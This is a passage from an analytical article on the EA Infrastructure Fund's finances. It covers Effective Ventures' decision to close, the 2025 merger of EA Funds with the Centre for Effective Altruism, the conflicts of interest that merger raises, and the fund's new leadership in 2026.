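The Long-Term Future Fund had used its full match by 21 December 2023. The EAIF had reached only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and EA Funds did not expect it to get the rest before the end-of-January deadline.

In the fund's payout report, *March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported final donations of about $1.2 million over nine months, or roughly $133,000 a month. This was twice what Parikh had forecast. Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million of it at two to one, adding around $2 million and bringing the total to $3.2 million. About $1.5 million of the available match went unused.

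The shortage Parikh had predicted did not occur either. The EAIF paid out $1.39 million in the nine and a half months to March 2024, an average of $146,000 a month, and had about $2.3 million in reserve. Either the estimate of $800,000 a month was much too high, or the fund lacked the managers or applications to spend that much. Parikh, who had warned that chairs would be hard to replace, was still interim chair.

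Open Philanthropy continued to support EA Funds. In December 2023 it recommended two grants totalling $5,026,513, recorded in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support* (2023). The money was for operating costs and for grants by the EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund. The two grants probably included the matching money, though the match does not appear in the grant record.

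By 2025 the fund was short of money. According to *EAIF is now more funding constrained* (2025), Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, and established projects were applying to the EAIF instead. The fund had given one of them $393,510. It had become more useful as an alternative to Open Philanthropy, partly because Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund less.

After the separation, the host still depended on the same funder, Open Philanthropy. In the year to June 2025, the foundation gave £7.08 million of the £11.24 million that EV UK received in donations and grants, or 63%, up from 47% the year before. These figures cover all of the charity's projects and do not show how much reached the EAIF. Zabel remained a trustee of EV UK until March 2024. Eli Rose, one of the charity's three trustees in the year to June 2025, worked for Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures disclosed that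 Rose had significant influence over some of the foundation's decisions about funding Effective Ventures projects. Until EA Funds left, Rose was also one of the three people legally responsible for EV UK's share of the EAIF's money.

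## How the fund left Effective Ventures and rejoined CEA

In November 2023, the trustees of EV UK decided to move every project out of the charity and then close it, and the board of EV US decided to do the same with its charity. EA Funds therefore needed a new legal host. On 1 July 2025, it merged with CEA, which had managed it until 2020. CEA was still a project of Effective Ventures on that date, and remained one in February 2026, so the merger changed who managed EA Funds but did not immediately change who legally owned the money.

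### Why Effective Ventures decided to close

Robinson announced the decision in December 2023, in the same post as the FTX settlement. Sharing a charity had made it easier for new projects to start, Robinson wrote in *EV updates*, but the events of the past year had made the downsides of centralisation "much more salient". Robinson added that many projects were now well established and could benefit from structures suited to their needs. Robinson expected the departures to take one to two years and to cause some friction.

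Now that the projects are separate charities, a claim against one can no longer threaten the others in the way that the claim from FTX's estate did. Each project can also decide how much risk to accept. Inside a single charity, a project that courts controversy or tries an unusual legal arrangement exposes more cautious projects to the risk as well. A board that oversees one organisation can also give it more time than trustees who oversee a dozen.

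Robinson thought that another organisation could do fiscal sponsorship well, though Effective Ventures was badly placed to do it. Organisations were still asking to join Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed.

Five projects completed their moves out of EV UK between August 2024 and April 2025, according to Giving What We Can and the accounts of Effective Ventures:

| Project | Date of departure |
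|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |

These projects became legally separate when they left Effective Ventures, but many of the same people continued to oversee them. 80,000 Hours set up one entity for its core operations and another called a foundation, each with its own board. CEA's chief operating officer, who had sat on an Effective Ventures board, joined the core operations board. Effective Ventures' general counsel, who was about to move to CEA, joined the foundation's board.

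EV UK's income fell from £140.6 million in the year ending June 2022 to £12.1 million in the year ending June 2025, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Departures explain only part of the fall, since the first figure predates the collapse of FTX. The number of employees fell from 109 to 68 in the year ending June 2025.

EV UK also had to sell Wytham Abbey, its conference venue near Oxford. It wrote down the building's value by £8.6 million and sold it for £6 million in November 2025. The loss came entirely out of the charity's unrestricted money, so it did not reduce the EAIF's balance.

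The trustees of EV UK expect the charity to wind down "in 2026 or beyond" and do not intend to sponsor anything new. Effective Ventures' accounts for the year to June 2025 dropped the usual assumption that the organisation would carry on operating, but this did not change any of the figures.

### Why EA Funds did not leave alone

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced its own departure from Effective Ventures in January 2024 and expected it to take 12 to 24 months. CEA had to create legal entities, hire finance and legal staff, and sort out visas and intellectual property. EA Funds would have faced much of the same work with far fewer people.

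EA Funds had two full-time employees in April 2025, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. Its annual turnover was in the eight figures. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Parikh, Robinson and CEA's chief of staff, Oscar, wrote that EA Funds depended on Effective Ventures more than other projects did, because its operations were unusually complex and it had little operational expertise. It worked in several countries and made grants under complicated regulations.

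An independent EA Funds would probably have needed a charity in both Britain and the United States to keep offering donors tax relief, each with trustees, accounts and someone to check grants. CEA and EA Funds left Effective Ventures together, so they had to create only one set of legal entities. CEA was already building an operations team, which grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025. Nine of the people who joined CEA that year came from EV Ops, which had done this work for Effective Ventures' projects. CEA's grants lead, for example, had been a grants administrator at Effective Ventures.

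This explains why EA Funds needed a host, but not why the host had to be CEA. Parikh, Robinson and Oscar compared the merger with staying in Effective Ventures, which was closing, and with full independence. They did not discuss moving to another fiscal sponsor, which could have supplied accountants and lawyers without running conferences or supporting local groups. Such a sponsor might have been hard to find for a grantmaker of this size, and it could not have met the merger's other aims. CEA wanted to raise more money for the funds through its events and website, and to use their grants in its strategy for strengthening the movement.

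### The terms of the merger

CEA and EA Funds decided to merge in early 2025 and announced the decision in April. Fund managers would still recommend grants, but CEA would check them instead of Effective Ventures, and each fund's money would remain restricted. If a fund's staff or methods changed greatly, CEA would consider renaming it so that donors noticed. CEA thought this was most likely for the Long-Term Future Fund.

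The announcement also set rules for keeping CEA's operating money separate from the funds' grant money. The EAIF had previously given CEA money for its general costs, but EA Funds would no longer make grants towards CEA's running costs. CEA also did not intend to use its operating money for the funds' grants. Donations meant for EA Funds' own running costs would cover CEA's costs of running EA Funds.

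Under these rules, CEA had to cover EA Funds' £141,442 operating deficit from operating money, not from the funds' grant money. Open Philanthropy was paying EA Funds' operating costs, and CEA and EA Funds expected it to keep doing so through its support for CEA. Open Philanthropy had also funded the grants in 2023 but had since stopped.

CEA made one possible exception, for local and national groups, because its Groups team and the EAIF both funded them. It had not yet decided how to divide this work or whether to put some of its own money into the combined grantmaking. The EAIF might also make grants that overlapped with CEA's. For example, the EAIF had paid $93,000 for Effective Altruism Australia's first paid chief executive, and in 2026 the group was also receiving one of CEA's Community Building Grants.

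Separate accounts cannot fully separate the two budgets when the EAIF pays for something CEA would otherwise have funded. CEA can then spend the money it saves elsewhere, even though none of the EAIF's donations enter CEA's own balance.

The merger first affected applicants through a pause in grant processing in June and July 2025. EA Funds warned that requests made after 9 May would have to wait until at least 1 August, so someone who applied for a salary on 10 May would wait nearly twelve weeks or longer. The pause was meant to allow for the move out of Effective Ventures, but the move did not happen that summer.

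Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, explained in their progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*, that the move had taken longer than planned. CEA and EA Funds had merged inside Effective Ventures instead. The two EV charities still owned the EAIF's money, and their trustees, including Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), were still legally responsible for it. The immediate change was that EA Funds once again answered to CEA's chief executive, reversing the separation of 2020.

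Parikh, Robinson and Oscar argued that CEA had become a different organisation since then, with more staff and better internal systems. They expected EA Funds to take some of CEA's focus, but thought the added stability justified this.

### Funding CEA's competitors

Effective Ventures was closing partly to separate risks, and the merger joined some of them together again. Once CEA leaves Effective Ventures, the charity that holds the EAIF's donations will also be responsible for conferences, an online forum and an office building in Oxford. It could face a claim over an accident at a conference, for example. It will still carry far fewer risks than Effective Ventures did in 2022, when about a dozen projects shared it, and the new board will have only one organisation to oversee. EA Funds therefore keeps most of the reduction in legal risk and most of the board attention that the closure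 was meant to provide.

The harder problem is that some applicants may compete with CEA. CEA runs events, courses and support for groups, and the EAIF is one of very few funders of this kind of work. A team that wants to start a conference because it thinks CEA's are badly designed may have to apply to fund managers who work for CEA, and CEA staff will then check any grant those managers recommend. Before the merger, CEA and the EAIF already shared trustees, but EA Funds ran its grantmaking independently of CEA.

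CEA admitted that the merger could make it harder for projects that compete with it to get funding. It wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that its grantmakers might favour CEA's interests "in a way we cannot entirely eliminate or correct for". It said both organisations were aimed at improving the world, "not protecting CEA programs from competition or criticism". It invited feedback and said it would welcome other well-run funders.

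The admission is candid, but the reply offers good intentions and no safeguard. A fund manager can sincerely want the best outcome for the world and still overrate a colleague's programme, because they know its staff and hear about its successes every week. CEA could have promised to have someone outside the organisation assess applications from its competitors, or published how often such applications succeed. New funders would help, but they would have to come from elsewhere, and CEA's welcome does not make them more likely to appear.

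CEA's strategy also creates a conflict for unbiased grantmakers. CEA wanted the merger partly because making grants would increase its ability to "coordinate, steer and strengthen the ecosystem". A grantmaker who follows that strategy may turn down a good project because its aims differ from CEA's.

Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, has said that CEA runs programmes itself, while the EAIF can support independent research, new organisations and other work that CEA is not best placed to do. Watine thinks the fund is valuable partly because it can pay for things CEA would not prioritise. This is a sensible guide for projects unlike CEA's own, but a rival conference or course would compete with CEA's programmes and most needs a funder willing to believe that CEA is doing something badly.

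The EAIF's small team makes this more pressing. In mid-2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* listed Harris, who had been one of the fund's two managers in November 2025, as the lead of CEA's online courses. Harris may not have held both jobs at once, but anyone who did would have a conflict of interest when judging an application from a competing course. EA Funds' existing rule keeps managers from arguing for grants to applicants they have close ties to, but a manager can have just as strong an interest in arguing against a grant.

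Comments on the announcement were mostly friendly, and one reader praised its section on tradeoffs. The chair of the Animal Welfare Fund welcomed the extra help with fundraising and said the fund would keep its own evaluation process. The merger poses less risk to that fund because CEA does not run farm animal charities that compete for its grants.

The Animal Welfare Fund has also become CEA's main example of what the merger might achieve. Zach and Oscar reported that it raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. But this is better evidence for full-time leadership than for joining CEA, because EA Funds had hired the fund's full-time chair before the merger, which took effect halfway through the year.

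### Robinson's two jobs

Robinson became chief executive of CEA in February 2024 and remained chief executive of EV US while CEA prepared to leave. The two organisations had different interests in the terms of the separation. EV US had to protect itself from leftover liabilities and ensure that restricted money went to a suitable recipient, while CEA wanted to take over staff, money and contracts on favourable terms.

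Robinson planned to disclose conflicts of interest, such as over CEA's departure, to the board of EV US, which would exclude Robinson from decisions where appropriate. To concentrate on CEA, Robinson had also handed many duties at EV US to Rob Gledhill, the chief executive of EV UK. Robinson argued that the interests of CEA and Effective Ventures largely coincided while CEA remained part of it, because anything that harmed Effective Ventures would harm CEA too.

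That is true of a lawsuit, but less true of the terms on which CEA leaves. Recusal can keep a chief executive out of the final vote, but the trustees will still depend on executives to draft and explain the options. Effective Ventures says Gledhill was CEA's head of groups before running EV UK, and so was not a complete outsider either. The trustees therefore had to provide most of the independent scrutiny themselves, though this does not suggest that anyone acted improperly.

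EA Funds' interests also needed protecting. Parikh, its project lead, agreed to the merger and helped write the announcement. Donors and grantees had no vote, but the restriction on the grant money protected donors regardless of what the executives agreed to.

### CEA and Effective Ventures in 2026

In February 2026, CEA was aiming to leave Effective Ventures in the first half of the year. It was already the last project there, and a commenter on Zach and Oscar's report asked why it should still leave. CEA replied that it wanted a legal structure built for one independent organisation. For example, Effective Ventures' structure required a chief executive in each country, while the new structure would need only one overall.

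The commenter had a point. The main reason for closing Effective Ventures had largely disappeared, because CEA was the only active project left and no longer faced risks from what other projects might do. Staying would also have avoided another transfer of donations, staff and contracts. New entities could still help to separate CEA from claims over Effective Ventures' past, though how far would depend on which liabilities they took on. CEA evidently thought a simpler structure was worth the trouble of moving.

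It is unclear whether or when CEA completed the move. In April, CEA's website still described CEA as an Effective Ventures project. By the summer, *Meet the team* described one employee's work on the departure as a previous job. It also listed Effective Ventures' former head of finance and EV US's former general counsel among CEA's staff. This suggests that most of the practical work was over, but it does not prove that ownership of the EAIF's donations has changed. CEA's February report did not name the new entities or their trustees.

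EV UK had not dissolved by the spring of 2026. In May, the latest document listed on Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* page was the accounts filed in February, and Open Charities still showed it as a registered charity. Its website still listed three trustees and a chief executive in August. A charity can exist for some time after its last project leaves, since it has to settle debts, transfer property and file final accounts. Robinson had said in the discussion of *EV updates* that EV UK's eventual legal status was undecided, but that anything left would be minimal.

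### New leadership for the fund

The EAIF changed little in the first months after the merger. Zach and Oscar wrote that it had been in "maintenance mode" while CEA looked for people to lead it. In November 2025, Besceli expected the fund to end the year with $0.9 million, so it would need to raise $1.9 million to repeat that year's $2.8 million of grants in 2026.

CEA had started looking for a director of EA Funds in June 2025, before the merger took effect. It chose Watine, who had spent 15 years at Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that tests ways of reducing poverty. After three months in the job, Watine concluded that each fund needed a full-time leader. Part-time managers knew their fields well, but some applicants had waited too long for decisions and the funds had done too little to find new donors.

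In April 2026, CEA advertised for a Head of the EAIF to lead its grantmaking, set its strategy and raise money. Applicants did not need grantmaking experience. CEA extended the application deadline from 22 April to 3 May. It is unclear whom CEA appointed. Watine left the largest questions to the new head, including which projects the fund should support and how it should differ from other funders.

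The new head will also oversee Community Building Grants, which CEA's Groups team had run since 2018. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026) listed 11 recipients for the year, mostly national groups such as those in Germany and France. CEA found that most of the programme's value came from the money, so it kept the grants and phased out regular check-ins and other support. Some groups had asked for more support, and CEA expected the cut to make good organisers harder to recruit and keep. One commenter wondered whether CEA had undervalued encouragement and accountability because they are hard to measure.

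The transfer settles who will evaluate these grants, a question the merger had left open. Coefficient Giving's money for the programme will stay separate from the EAIF's, and CEA will not count it as money the EAIF has raised. The programme remains closed to new applicants, but other local and national groups can still apply to the EAIF. CEA expects to decide on the long-term arrangement in late 2026 or early 2027.

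Putting one person in charge of both programmes should prevent them from paying for the same thing twice, and it lets that person compare all the groups. It also removes a second opinion, because a group that loses its Community Building Grant will now have to ask the same person again. Previously, it could ask the EAIF for funding, and the EAIF's managers worked separately from CEA's Groups team.
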